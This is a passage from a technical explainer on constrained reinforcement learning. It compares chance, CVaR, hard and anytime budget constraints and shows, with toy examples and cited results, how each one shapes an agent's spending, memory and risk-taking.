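Written with a multiplier, a chance constraint adds a fixed penalty to every episode that exceeds the budget:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E\big[R-\lambda\,\mathbf 1\{C>d\}\big],$$

where $\mathbf 1\{C>d\}$ is 1 if the total exceeds $d$ and 0 otherwise. Once an agent has gone over budget, further spending adds nothing to the penalty. If more cost brings more reward, the agent should spend as much as it can for the rest of the episode.

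In the ten-step example, suppose the total cost may exceed 10 in at most a tenth of episodes. In nine episodes out of ten, the best policy spends its whole budget of 10 in the last step and earns 11. In the remaining tenth of episodes, the most the constraint allows, it spends the maximum of 10 in every step, for a total cost of 100 and a reward of 101. The average reward is 20.0, compared with 11.0 if the agent never went over budget, and the average cost is 19, almost twice the budget.

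In *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*, Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023) find the same incentive when the constraint limits the probability of ever leaving a safe region. Their controller minimises an operating expense and receives a bonus at the end if the system has stayed safe throughout. They add a flag to the state that drops from 1 to 0 the first time the system leaves the safe region, then stays at 0. From then on the bonus is lost, and the controller only minimises the operating expense. They call such policies "controversial" for many applications and warn that, when every safe action is expensive, the optimal controller may favour actions that are likely to violate safety.

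### A free allowance and a steep price

CVaR replaces the fixed penalty with one that grows with the overspend. The key is a formula by Rockafellar and Uryasev, which Chow and colleagues use as their definition. In terms of the worst fraction $\alpha$,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\min_\nu\Big\{\nu+\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb E\big[[C-\nu]_+\big]\Big\}.$$

To see why it works, suppose the threshold $\nu$ rises by one unit. The first term rises by 1, and the second falls by about $\Pr(C>\nu)/\alpha$ because the excess shrinks by one unit in every episode above the threshold. The two changes balance when $\Pr(C>\nu)=\alpha$, which makes $\nu$ the value at risk. The second term is then the average excess over $\nu$ among the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes, and adding $\nu$ gives their average cost.

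For the policy with ten episodes at 100 and $\alpha=0.2$, the expression equals $50+\nu/2$ for any $\nu$ between 0 and 100. Its minimum, at $\nu=0$, is 50, as before.

Now hold $\nu$ fixed and attach a multiplier $\lambda$ to the constraint $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)\le d$. Apart from a constant, the agent maximises

$$\mathbb E\Big[R-\frac{\lambda}{\alpha}\,[C-\nu]_+\Big].$$

The agent incurs no penalty until the episode's total cost reaches $\nu$. Each unit of cost beyond that adds a penalty of $\lambda/\alpha$, which is ten times the multiplier when $\alpha=0.1$. Dividing by $\alpha$ compensates for how rarely the penalty applies, since only the worst episodes exceed the threshold.

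Unlike a chance constraint, a CVaR constraint gives an agent that is already over the threshold a reason to stop, because it penalizes every further unit. But it penalizes each of those units equally, whereas a penalty on the square of the total would increase with each one.

Jiang and colleagues turn both incentives into penalties that an ordinary learning algorithm can apply step by step. For a chance constraint, the agent receives a one-time penalty when its total cost crosses the budget and a fixed penalty at every later step. They choose the one-time penalty so that the total penalty for the episode is the same regardless of when the crossing happens or how much cost follows. For their constraint on the expected excess, they penalize the agent first for the amount by which it crosses the budget and then for each further unit of cost. This second penalty is the Rockafellar–Uryasev penalty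 with the threshold fixed at the budget.

In the ten-step example, a CVaR limit of 10 removes the agent's incentive to exceed the budget in one episode out of ten. Each unit of cost yields at most 1.1 units of reward, and the mean cost can't exceed the CVaR, so the average reward is at most 11. The agent reaches 11 by incurring 10 units of cost in the last step of every episode, the same burst as under the ordinary budget.

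The CVaR limit forces the agent to spend more evenly across episodes. In the earlier example, an agent that knew each morning whether the last step would give extra reward could spend 20 units on good days and none on others without losing reward. Its average cost over the worst tenth of days would then be 20, which a CVaR limit of 10 forbids.

### Why timing within an episode makes no difference

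Chance and CVaR constraints depend only on the probability distribution of the total $C$. Rearranging the costs within each episode without changing their total therefore leaves the violation probability, the value at risk and the CVaR unchanged. The steady van and the sprint van both have a total cost of exactly 60 per shift, so these constraints cannot distinguish between them for any choice of $\alpha$ or $\delta$.

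A CVaR constraint also still gives the agent an incentive to save up its cost allowance. The penalty on each additional unit of cost depends on the total cost so far in the episode, not on the step in which the agent incurs it. The agent therefore uses its penalty-free allowance wherever a unit of cost earns the most reward, even if that means using it all in one step.

Applying CVaR to the cost of single steps can make it sensitive to bursts. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues, 2025) does this by limiting the CVaR of the cost of a step drawn at random from the policy's occupancy measure. *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly minimises the CVaR of the cost in one period of a system that runs indefinitely.

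Whether this catches a burst depends on the fraction. For the three vans, the average excess speed in the worst minutes is:

| Van | Worst 10% of minutes | Worst 1% of minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1 km/h | 1 km/h |
| Sprint | 1 km/h | 10 km/h |
| Bad-day | 1 km/h | 1 km/h |

Averaging the sprint over a tenth of a shift, or 60 minutes, gives the same 1 km/h as steady speeding. The sprint stands out only when the fraction is smaller than a tenth. The bad-day van never stands out, because its minutes, pooled over all shifts, look the same as the steady van's. A designer who worries about both bursts and bad days needs two constraints, one on steps and one on episode totals.

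### A budget of risk

Engineers call a limit on the probability of a violation at any step, such as a collision, a joint chance constraint. It is hard to handle directly because it depends on the whole sequence of states. A common shortcut is the inequality that Wachi and colleagues use to turn a very small expected budget into strong protection, known as the union bound or Boole's inequality:

$$\Pr(\text{violation at some step})\ \le\ \sum_t \Pr(\text{violation at step }t).$$

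If the overall tolerance is $\delta$, the designer can give each step its own tolerance $\delta_t$ and require $\sum_t\delta_t\le\delta$. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) calls this risk allocation and compares it to dividing a limited resource. The planner chooses the split that gives the best performance, which need not be even. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) uses risk allocation in a controller that repeatedly plans a few steps ahead.

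The risk budget is additive, so it creates the same incentives as the linear constraint, with probability in place of cost. Suppose the van may have a collision on at most 1% of its shifts. Spread evenly over a 600-minute shift, that is a risk of 1 in 60,000 per minute. But the planner can also use the whole 1% on one dangerous overtaking manoeuvre and keep the risk near zero for the rest of the shift, and it will if that manoeuvre offers the most reward per unit of risk.

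The union bound is accurate when violations are isolated and very loose when they come in long runs. If any speeding counts as a violation, the sprint van's probabilities add up to 1, which is the true probability that it speeds at some point in a shift. The bad-day van's probabilities add up to 60, but its true probability is 0.1. Schmid and colleagues note that the approximation is known to be conservative, especially over long horizons. They avoid it by using a flag that records only whether a violation has occurred.

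The looser, additive constraint does have an advantage, though. Each further step in an unsafe state uses up more of the risk budget, so an agent that has already violated the limit still has a reason to return to safety. Under the exact constraint, further violations in the same episode make no difference.

### How agents learn these constraints

Chow and colleagues simultaneously move the threshold $\nu$ towards the value at risk, change the policy to earn more reward and incur less excess over $\nu$, and raise the multiplier while the estimated CVaR is above the limit. They prove that this converges to a locally optimal policy. Both the penalty in the CVaR formula and the penalty for crossing a budget depend on past spending, so the agent's state must include its running total.

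Most newer methods keep this outline and change how they estimate the tail.

**Distributional critics.** A critic is a network that predicts future reward or cost from the current state and action. An ordinary critic predicts the average, while a distributional one predicts many quantiles, such as the cost that 90% or 99% of continuations stay below. In *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026) estimate CVaR by averaging the predicted quantiles in the worst fraction $\alpha$, and they set the multiplier from the CVaR of recent episodes. They prove that a root-mean-square error of $e$ in the quantile predictions changes the CVaR estimate by at most $e/\sqrt\alpha$, which is about $3.2e$ for the worst tenth and $10e$ for the worst hundredth.

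Their method had the lowest cost in 7 of 10 Safety-Gymnasium tasks, but Tetteh and Fleming point out that the tables list mean costs, so the result is little evidence about the tail. They also distinguish the cost still to come from a given state, which the critic estimates, from the total cost of an episode, which sets the multiplier. Penalising the worst continuations from every state can make an agent cautious in the middle of an episode that would have ended well within budget.

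**Optimized certainty equivalents.** These generalise the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula by replacing $[C-\nu]_+/\alpha$ with another function $g$:

$$\rho(C)=\inf_\nu\big\{\nu+\mathbb E[g(C-\nu)]\big\}.$$

For instance, choosing $g(u)=u+\kappa u^2$ gives the mean plus $\kappa$ times the variance. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) lists CVaR, mean-variance criteria and the entropic risk, which is based on an exponential, as members of the family. Once $\nu$ is fixed, only an expectation remains, which helps with learning.

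Lee and colleagues apply the formula to single steps, so fixing $\nu$ leaves an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a modified reward at each step. An outer loop then adjusts $\nu$ and the multiplier. In four navigation tasks their agents had zero cost over the last ten test episodes, but the effect on reward varied widely. In one task the reward fell from 24.3 without constraints to 2.6, and in another it rose from 0.9 to 2.4. The method needs a lot of computation because each update of $\nu$ and the multiplier requires a nearly optimal policy.

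**Utility constraints.** Moghimi and Ávila Pires fix the threshold at the budget $b$ and require $\mathbb E[[C-b]_+]\le0$. As written, this is a hard budget, since an average of nonnegative numbers is zero only if they are all zero. In practice they allow a small tolerance, so the constraint limits the expected excess. The agent receives its remaining budget as an input and trains with many budgets, so the owner can change the budget later without retraining.

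They tested the method on a task in which a simulated car drives to a series of goals among hazards, with a budget of 25. The first two rows differ only in whether the constraint concerns the excess or the mean:

| Constraint | Mean reward | Mean cost | Episodes over budget | Mean cost of those episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36.4% | 46.0 |
| Expected excess | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% | 31.4 |
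| Expected excess, trained for this budget only | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33.3 |

Limiting the excess cut the share of episodes over budget by about three quarters and reduced the reward by only 2%. But the agent also spent less than half as much on average, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement a lower limit on the mean would have achieved.

**Cantelli bounds.** Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, avoid estimating the tail at all. They use an inequality that needs only the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the episode cost. If $\mu<d$,

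$$\Pr(C\ge d)\ \le\ \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+(d-\mu)^2}.$$

No bound based only on the mean and standard deviation can be tighter, as the policy with ten episodes at 100 shows. Its mean is 10 and its standard deviation is 30, so the bound on the probability of reaching 100 is $900/(900+8{,}100)=0.1$, which equals the true probability. For most other distributions the bound is far too high. It guarantees a tolerance of 2% only if the mean is at least seven standard deviations below the budget.

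The inequality also gives the agent a reason to limit cost in an episode that is already over budget, because extra cost there raises both the mean and the variance. To learn the variance, the algorithm assigns each step a penalty of $c_t^2+2y_tc_t$, where $y_t$ is the cost so far. Without discounting, these penalties add up to the square of the episode's total cost. A single step with cost 10 gets a penalty of 100. Ten steps with cost 1 get penalties of 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 19, which also add up to 100. The squared penalty therefore depends on the total cost, so it gives the agent no reason to spread that cost over more steps.

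In one of their tasks, a four-legged robot earned reward for running forward while its battery use counted as cost. At most 2% of episodes could exceed the budget, and each method trained 30 times:

| Method | Episodes over budget | Mean reward | Training runs within the 2% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 69.4% | 1,321 | 0% |
| Chance constraint, counting violations | 3.0% | 203 | 0% |
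| CVaR constraint with a multiplier | 4.8% | 48 | 3% |
| CVaR constraint with a distributional critic | 3.8% | 123 | 0% |
| Cantelli bound | 0.2% | 81 | 100% |

Any policy that satisfies the CVaR constraint also satisfies the chance constraint, so the two CVaR methods must have failed in training or estimation. The Cantelli method was reliable but much more conservative than necessary. The Cantelli condition was still unmet at the end of every run, yet the robot exceeded its budget only a tenth as often as the limit allowed.

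In a second task, a walk across an icy grid, the Cantelli method earned a reward of 0.67, compared with 0.93 for the CVaR method with a distributional critic. The Cantelli method stayed within the limit in 87% of runs, compared with 53% for the CVaR method.

It would be dangerous to assume that costs follow a bell curve, even though doing so would remove most of this caution. For the trained running robots, the violation rate predicted under that assumption was about two million times lower than the real one.

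### Rare samples and noisy gradients

One objection to all tail constraints is that the agent has to learn from events it seldom observes. In a batch of 1,000 episodes, about 20 belong to the worst 2%. If the probability of a violation is 2%, an estimate from that batch has a typical error of 22% of that probability. If the probability is 0.1%, the batch contains about one violation, and the typical error is as large as the probability itself. The gradient used to update the policy depends on the same few episodes.

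Tangri and Calliess work out how this noise grows. The variance, relative to the quantity being estimated, is proportional to $1/(pN)$ when the algorithm counts violations, where $p$ is the probability of a violation and $N$ is the number of episodes. It is proportional to $1/(\alpha N)$ for CVaR and to $1/(fN)$ for their own method, where $f$ is the share of episodes with any cost. A running robot uses its battery in every episode, so $f$ is 1 and a stricter limit adds no noise. If the only cost is a rare crash, $f$ is tiny and their method loses its advantage.

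In theory, direct estimates can also require a lot of data. By the formula in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, estimating a violation probability to within one percentage point with 99% confidence takes about 120,000 episodes per update, and estimating the gradient can take more. The experiments needed less data than the theory calls for. Policies trained in simulation ran on a humanoid robot and a small drone without further training, although the practical algorithm did not satisfy all the assumptions behind the guarantee.

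Hou and colleagues use disagreement between cost critics in place of the rare samples. They train five critics on different random selections of the data and penalise actions for which the critics' estimates differ. In 175 training runs on five tasks, no competing method had both a higher average reward and a lower average CVaR in any task. But the critics' estimates can be similar and all wrong, and the penalty applies only while the multiplier on mean cost is above zero. Hou and colleagues say that the method provides no safety guarantee.

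Another approach extrapolates from moderately bad episodes to very bad ones. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) builds on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate things like the height of a once-in-a-century flood from shorter records. The method uses the costs above a high threshold to estimate the far tail. This makes sense if the worst episodes are more extreme versions of the bad ones. But a catastrophe with a separate cause, such as a brake failure in a van whose other bad days come from traffic, may not show up in the milder data.

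The usual way of optimising the CVaR of a whole episode is difficult partly because it gives the agent sparse rewards, as Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026) observe in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*. They reformulate the problem so that the agent receives a reward at every step, and prove that their algorithm converges.

The strongest reply to the objection about rare samples is that an agent can estimate the probability of a disaster by observing the separate events that lead to it, without observing the disaster itself. Suppose a disaster requires three failures in a row, each with a probability of 10%. It happens once in a thousand attempts, but a few hundred observations of each failure are enough to estimate its probability well. The algorithm in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (Lu and Yi, 2026)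 uses this idea. It estimates the probabilities of single transitions, then works backwards through every combination of state, remaining budget and time to calculate the probability of overspending. It uses the same observations to check every candidate policy.

They prove that the number of samples grows in proportion to the number of state-action pairs and to

$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}+\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)m^2},$$

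apart from logarithmic factors. Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, $\varepsilon$ is the permitted loss of reward, and $m$ is a safety margin below the allowed violation probability. The first term is the usual price of learning to earn reward, and the second is the price of certifying safety. They also prove that no method can do substantially better in the worst case.

So a chance constraint doesn't inherently require the agent to see many disasters. The result assumes finitely many states, each with only a few possible successors, and a simulator that can start from any of them. It also assumes a planner that can solve the resulting optimisation problem, which may take a very long time. A robot with continuously varying joint angles meets none of these conditions exactly, and the estimates for such robots still come mostly from whole episodes.

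## Which constraints make an agent keep track of its spending

An agent can incur all its cost in one burst without having saved up for it. Saving up means incurring less cost now so that more of the allowance is left for later, which only makes sense if past cost affects what the agent may do next. It does under a hard budget, but not under a limit on expected total cost.

Suppose an episode has ten steps and the agent can incur a cost of up to 10 in each. A unit of cost normally earns a reward of 1. Each step has a 10% chance of an urgent order, which doubles the reward for that step. The agent sees the order before it acts.

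With an expected budget of 10, the best policy spends 10 on every urgent order and nothing otherwise. Episodes average one urgent order, so the mean cost is 10 and the mean reward is 20. The agent doesn't need to keep track of its spending. If two urgent orders arrive in the same episode, it spends 10 on each. As a result, 35% of episodes cost nothing and 26% cost at least 20.

With a hard budget of 10, the agent saves its whole budget for the first urgent order. If no urgent order has arrived by the last step, it spends the budget at the ordinary rate. This earns 16.5 on average, but the agent has to remember whether it has spent the budget. Without that memory, it would have to fix a separate limit for each step in advance, with the limits adding up to 10, and it would earn only 11.

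The best policy produces bursts of 10 in both cases, but only the hard budget leads the agent to save up for them.

### Copying a policy without its memory

Any policy, however much its actions depend on the past, takes each action in each state at each step with some frequency. The division that recovers a policy from the linear programme turns these frequencies into a memoryless copy, whose actions depend only on the current state and the step number.

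The original policy and its copy start from the same distribution of states. If their state distributions match at step $t$, the copy takes each action in each state as often as the original does, so the distributions also match at step $t+1$. The two policies therefore have the same expected reward and cost. Results like this let Achiam and colleagues restrict their search to memoryless policies.

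The argument applies to every constraint that depends only on these frequencies, including a cap or convex penalty on each step's cost and a limit on the CVaR of a randomly drawn step's cost. Such constraints treat isolated high-cost periods the same as clusters of them, as *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning* notes about its own measure.

The copy can have a very different distribution of episode totals. The bad-day van decides each morning whether to speed all day, and must remember that decision. Its memoryless copy drives 1 km/h over the limit with probability 1/10 in each minute. The mean cost is still 60, and the average over the worst tenth of shifts falls from 600 to about 73. But the copy exceeds a budget of 60 on about 47% of shifts, compared with 10% for the original. Removing memory can therefore make a CVaR limit easier to meet and a chance constraint harder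 to meet.

Even under an expected budget, the right action in a state can depend on what happens in other episodes. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) gives a two-state example in which the best policy changes with the distribution of starting states, whereas in an unconstrained problem one policy is best from every state. An expected budget lets lower spending in some episodes offset higher spending in others, as in the earlier example with good days. This balance is built into the policy's fixed probabilities, so the agent doesn't need to know what it spent in previous episodes.

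The matching argument can fail for endless tasks without discounting if the policy cannot see the step number. *Optimal Constrained sc-LTL Planning in MDPs via Switching Policies* (2026) considers an agent with two sets of states to reach, one for its objective and one for its constraint. The best policy may have to change once the agent reaches one of the sets, so the agent must remember whether it has. Adding this fact to the state makes a memoryless policy sufficient again.

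### A game with two actions

Castellano and colleagues illustrate the difference between the two kinds of budget with a very small game. Going left gives one unit of reward and one unit of damage but leaves the state unchanged, while going right ends the episode.

Suppose the expected damage may not exceed 5. The best policy that sees only the state goes left with probability 5/6 every time. The total damage $C$ then follows

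$$\Pr(C=n)=\tfrac16\left(\tfrac56\right)^n,\qquad \mathbb E[C]=5 .$$

One episode in six ends immediately, with no damage and no reward. Damage exceeds 5 in about 33% of episodes and averages about 17.6 in the worst tenth. Under a hard budget of 5, the best policy goes left five times and then right, so the damage is 5 in every episode.

Both policies earn 5 on average, and the one that tracks its spending also satisfies the expected limit. Under that limit, an agent can therefore track its spending but earns no more by doing so. An algorithm that searches only among policies that depend solely on the current state will find the erratic one.

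Under the hard budget, a policy that sees only the state has to go right immediately. If it had any chance of going left, it would have some chance of doing so six times. The step number would solve this problem, because every move to the left causes damage. It is less useful in a second version of the game, in which going left causes damage only 60% of the time:

| What the policy sees | Hard budget of 5, certain damage | Hard budget of 5, 60% chance of damage | Expected limit of 5, 60% chance of damage |
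|---|---|---|---|
| State only | 0 | 0 | 8.3 |
| State and step number | 5 | 5 | 8.3 |
| State and damage so far | 5 | 8.3 | 8.3 |

The entries are the highest average rewards. An agent that sees only the step number has to stop after five moves to the left, since all five might have caused damage. If it counts the damage, it can continue until the fifth unit of damage, which takes 8.3 moves on average.

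The agent cannot wait in this game, so its moves to the left form a single unbroken run under any policy. The game therefore shows how memory affects the variation between episodes, but not whether an agent would delay its spending.

### Making the remaining budget part of the state

To plan under a hard budget, Castellano and colleagues add the unspent budget to the state. They prove that a policy that sees the original state and this number can do as well as one that sees the whole history. They also calculate the smallest budget, $k_*(s,a)$, with which the agent can safely take action $a$ in state $s$:

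$$k_*(s,a)=\max_{s'\ \text{possible}}\Big[\mathbf 1\{\text{damage possible}\}+\min_{a'}k_*(s',a')\Big].$$

The maximum covers every possible next state, however unlikely. If the next stretch of road might force three units of damage on the van, the van must reach it with at least three units of its damage budget left. A hard budget can therefore make an agent hold back some of its budget as a precaution, even when later spending earns no extra reward. If the danger passes, the agent may then spend the whole reserve at once.

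Because $k_*$ depends only on which transitions are possible, the agent can learn it without estimating their probabilities accurately. With 100 states, four actions and no possible transition less likely than 1%, the paper's formula requires about 1,600 samples of each state-action pair for 99% confidence. But a transition rarer than the assumed minimum could go unobserved, and the agent would then calculate $k_*$ as if that transition were impossible.

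Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, apply the same idea to costs of any size and to neural networks. They track a remaining budget $z_t$ that starts at $d$ and changes according to

$$z_{t+1}=\frac{z_t-c_t}{\gamma_c},$$

where $\gamma_c$ is the discount factor for cost. With $\gamma_c=1$, this is simply the unspent budget. The agent's reward then becomes

$$\tilde r_t=\begin{cases} r_t & \text{if } z_t\ge 0,\\ -n & \text{if } z_t<0,\end{cases}$$

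for some large penalty $n$. Any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can maximise this reward, and the best policy depends only on $s_t$ and $z_t$. As $n$ grows, the best achievable value approaches its value under a true hard budget. Since the budget $d$ is just the starting value of $z$, one policy can learn to handle many budgets.

With a finite $n$, an agent may still overspend deliberately if it gains more than it loses in later penalties. After overspending, it receives $-n$ at every step whatever it does, so, as under a chance constraint, it has no reason to limit further spending. Because the penalty starts one step after the overspend, the designer of a task with a fixed end must check the budget once more after the last step, or overspending on that step would go unpunished.

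None of this discourages a burst that stays within budget, so in the original ten-step example the agent still spends everything in the tenth step.

### Budgets that must hold at every moment

A van's fuel tank imposes a stricter rule than a limit on the day's total consumption, because the van cannot run on fuel that it will buy later. McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study rules of this kind, which they call anytime constraints. The accumulated cost must stay within the budget $B$ after every step, with probability one:

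$$\Pr\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{k}c_t\le B\ \text{ for every } k\Big)=1 .$$

Refuelling counts as a negative cost. If no cost is negative, the accumulated cost never falls, and the rule is the same as a hard budget.

An agent that doesn't remember its past costs can do arbitrarily badly, even with one state, two actions and two steps. For example, suppose the total cost must never exceed 1, and the first step costs 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever the agent does. In the second step, the agent can take a reward of 1,000 at a cost of 1, or do nothing. An agent that remembers the first cost can take the reward whenever that cost was 0, which gives it 500 on average. An agent that doesn't remember can never take the reward, because the first cost might have been 1. The gap between the two agents grows with the size of the reward, so it has no upper limit.

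Remembering the accumulated cost is enough, but finding the best policy can still be hard. Suppose the van can make three deliveries, one per step, and has a budget of 10:

| Delivery | Cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 9 |
| B | 5 | 7 |
| C | 5 | 7 |

Delivery A has the highest reward per unit of cost but leaves too little budget for B or C. The best plan under a hard budget is to make deliveries B and C, for a reward of 14. This is the knapsack problem, in which one chooses items of different weights and values for a bag with limited capacity. It is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly. McMahan and Zhu use it to prove that planning under an anytime constraint is hard even with one state, two actions and no randomness.

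An expected budget avoids the difficulty because the agent can in effect make a fraction of a delivery. It always makes delivery A and makes delivery B in 80% of episodes, for an average cost of 10 and an average reward of 14.6. However, the cost is 11 in the episodes where it makes both deliveries.

A hard budget never requires random choices. If a randomised policy always stays within budget, so does every action it might choose, and the agent can pick the best one each time.

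A small change in a hard budget can also cause a large change in the best reward. Cutting the budget in the example from 10 to 9.9 rules out choosing B and C together and reduces the best reward from 14 to 9. Under an expected budget, the same cut reduces it from 14.6 to 14.46. Methods that rely on small, smooth adjustments, such as raising or lowering a multiplier, are therefore poorly suited to hard budgets.

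With two budgets, even finding a policy that satisfies both can be NP-hard. Suppose a van has two batteries, each delivery must use only one of them, and each battery holds exactly half the energy all the deliveries need. The van can finish only if the deliveries can be split into two groups that need equal energy, and finding such a split is another well-known hard problem.

In practice, the difficulty depends largely on how finely one measures cost. If costs are whole numbers and the budget is 10, the agent has to distinguish only 11 totals, so the expanded problem is small. For finer measurements, McMahan and Zhu round the accumulated cost and allow the agent to exceed the budget by a small tolerance. If no single cost is too large, this gives a fast algorithm whose policies earn at least as much as the best policy under the exact budget.

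### Memory under an expected budget

In another paper, *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) argue that the remaining-budget variable is often crucial even when the constraint applies only to the average. They describe a robot that can take either of two paths through a hazardous area. Both paths are safe, but they cross, and switching from one to the other at the crossing can break the limit. They argue that the robot therefore needs to track which path it took to the crossing.

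Suppose the first path costs 8 before the crossing and 2 after it, the second costs 2 before and 8 after, and the budget is 10. A robot that remembers its path always has a total cost of 10. If it takes each path half of the time but chooses at random at the crossing, its totals are 4, 10, 10 and 16 with equal probability. Their average is still 10, as the copying argument requires. The robot therefore has good reason to remember past costs if every trip has to stay within 10, but not if only the average does. Memory may still make training easier under an average limit. Sootla and colleagues report that adding the variable and gradually raising the budget can stabilise learning in that case.

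Under an expected limit, an agent that tracks its exact remaining budget can also reach a state where that budget is too small. Suppose the van's expected budget is 6 and its next action costs 1. The lowest possible cost after that is 2 in light traffic or 6 in heavy traffic, each with probability 1/2. The lowest expected total is $1+4=5$, so the action is allowed. But the action leaves an exact budget of 5, which is less than the 6 required in heavy traffic.

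Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, propose a softer way to keep track. Let $V_C(s)$ be the lowest expected future cost from state $s$, and let $Q_C(s,a)$ be the same quantity if the agent first takes action $a$. Their budget $\delta$ then changes according to

$$\delta'=V_C(s')+\frac{\delta-Q_C(s,a)}{\gamma}.$$

Without discounting, the van has a surplus of $6-5=1$ before it knows the traffic. Its next budget is 3 in light traffic and 7 in heavy traffic. If it spends its whole budget, its total cost is 4 or 8, which averages 6. Bad luck therefore increases the budget, and only the agent's own choices reduce the surplus. The agent can still save surplus for later by choosing lower-cost actions now.

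This method keeps the expected cost within the limit but excludes some policies that the limit would allow. In a small grid world, it earned slightly less reward than the exact optimum when movement was noisy and matched it when movement was deterministic. Tracking a budget is useful here because the agent can learn which actions stay within it before learning to earn reward, without adjusting a multiplier along the way.

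A running tally can even introduce an incentive to save up that the expected limit lacks. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, consider a task without end in which average cost must stay within a limit. Their tally $z$ rises with each violation and falls when a step leaves slack. The agent's modified reward is

$$r_t+\Phi(z_t)-\Phi(z_{t+1}),$$

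where $\Phi$ is zero for $z\le0$, then curves upwards, and finally becomes a straight line. An agent that has built up a surplus of 100 can therefore exceed the limit by 1 for 100 steps without any penalty. The guarantee for this method concerns the signed sum of violations, so a burst after a long careful period is consistent with it.

### CVaR, memory and changes of plan

The CVaR of an episode's total, unlike its expected value, can depend on what the agent remembers. *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning via Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a history-dependent policy raises the CVaR of reward from 0.5 to 0.75. For rewards, the worst episodes have the lowest totals, so a higher CVaR is better.

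A two-step game can produce the same improvement. The agent first receives 0 or 1 with equal probability. It then chooses between a certain 0.5 and a coin toss for 0 or 2. With $\alpha=1/2$, the results are:

| Policy | Possible totals | Average of the worst half |
|---|---|---|
| Always take 0.5 | 0.5 or 1.5, equally likely | 0.5 |
| Always toss | 0, 1, 2 or 3, equally likely | 0.5 |
| Toss after 0, take 0.5 after 1 | 0 (25%), 1.5 (50%), 2 (25%) | 0.75 |

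Choosing randomly between the two options, regardless of the first reward, also gives 0.5. The agent can do better only if it remembers the first reward.

However, the agent only needs to track how its running total compares with a threshold, as it does under a CVaR limit on cost. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) notes that a deterministic policy can achieve the best CVaR if it sees the state and the remaining distance to the threshold. Muni and colleagues calculate the best actions for all starting thresholds in a single run.

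Most algorithms that track the running total round it to a grid. Under Wang and colleagues' bound, a grid spacing of 0.01 reduces the CVaR of the worst tenth of outcomes by at most 0.11. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) observes that, in practice, designers may settle for a memoryless policy because it is simpler.

An agent that uses CVaR can also prefer to abandon its own plan partway through, which is called time inconsistency. At the start of the two-step game, the best plan is to toss the coin after receiving 0. But an agent that receives 0 and then computes the CVaR of what remains would prefer the certain 0.5, because the worst half of the coin toss is 0.

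Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions in Markov Decision Processes*, examine agents that track a risk level between 0 and 1, updated after each random event, instead of a running total, which can take any value. The risk level is more compact, but planning with it can overestimate what a policy achieves. In the two-step game, it gives a value of 0.83, although no policy can do better than 0.75. The calculation in effect lets the agent choose its action after learning which outcomes count as the worst. They also prove that in some problems no single policy based on this risk level is optimal for every initial level.

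Another way to avoid time inconsistency is to apply the risk measure afresh at each step:

$$Q_t(s,a)=r_t(s,a)+\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(V_{t+1}(s')\big).$$

Wang and colleagues call this dynamic risk, as opposed to static risk, which applies the measure once to the total reward. Adding the same amount to every outcome raises CVaR by that amount, so under dynamic risk the reward an agent has already received doesn't affect which action is best, and the agent doesn't need to remember it. In the two-step game, the agent always takes the certain 0.5 and never has a reason to change its plan, but the CVaR of its total reward is only 0.5.

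Dynamic risk can also be much more cautious than CVaR applied to an episode's total cost. Suppose each of three independent steps has a 10% chance of costing 1. The worst tenth of episodes have an average cost of 1.29. Applying CVaR at each step counts only the worst tenth of outcomes at that step, so each step contributes 1 and the total is 3, which occurs in one episode in a thousand.

An agent that maximises the dynamic risk of its reward needs no memory of past rewards, but one that maximises expected reward under a limit on the dynamic risk of its cost may need to remember past spending. For a small enough $\alpha$, the step-by-step CVaR equals the largest possible total cost, so the limit becomes a hard budget and past spending matters. Like a limit on the CVaR of the total, a limit on the step-by-step CVaR doesn't discourage a planned burst of spending, because without randomness the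 step-by-step CVaR is the total cost.

### Interest on unspent budget

Discounting gives later costs less weight, and the *Sauté RL* update implements this by increasing the unspent budget at each step. At $\gamma_c=0.99$, the increase is about 1% per step, so an unspent budget of 10 grows to about 1,500 by step 500.

After discounting, a cost at step 500 counts for only 0.7% of the same cost at the start. In an episode of 1,000 steps, an agent that incurs a cost of 1 in each of the last 500 steps uses up only 0.65 units of the discounted budget, which is less than a single cost of 1 in the first step would use.

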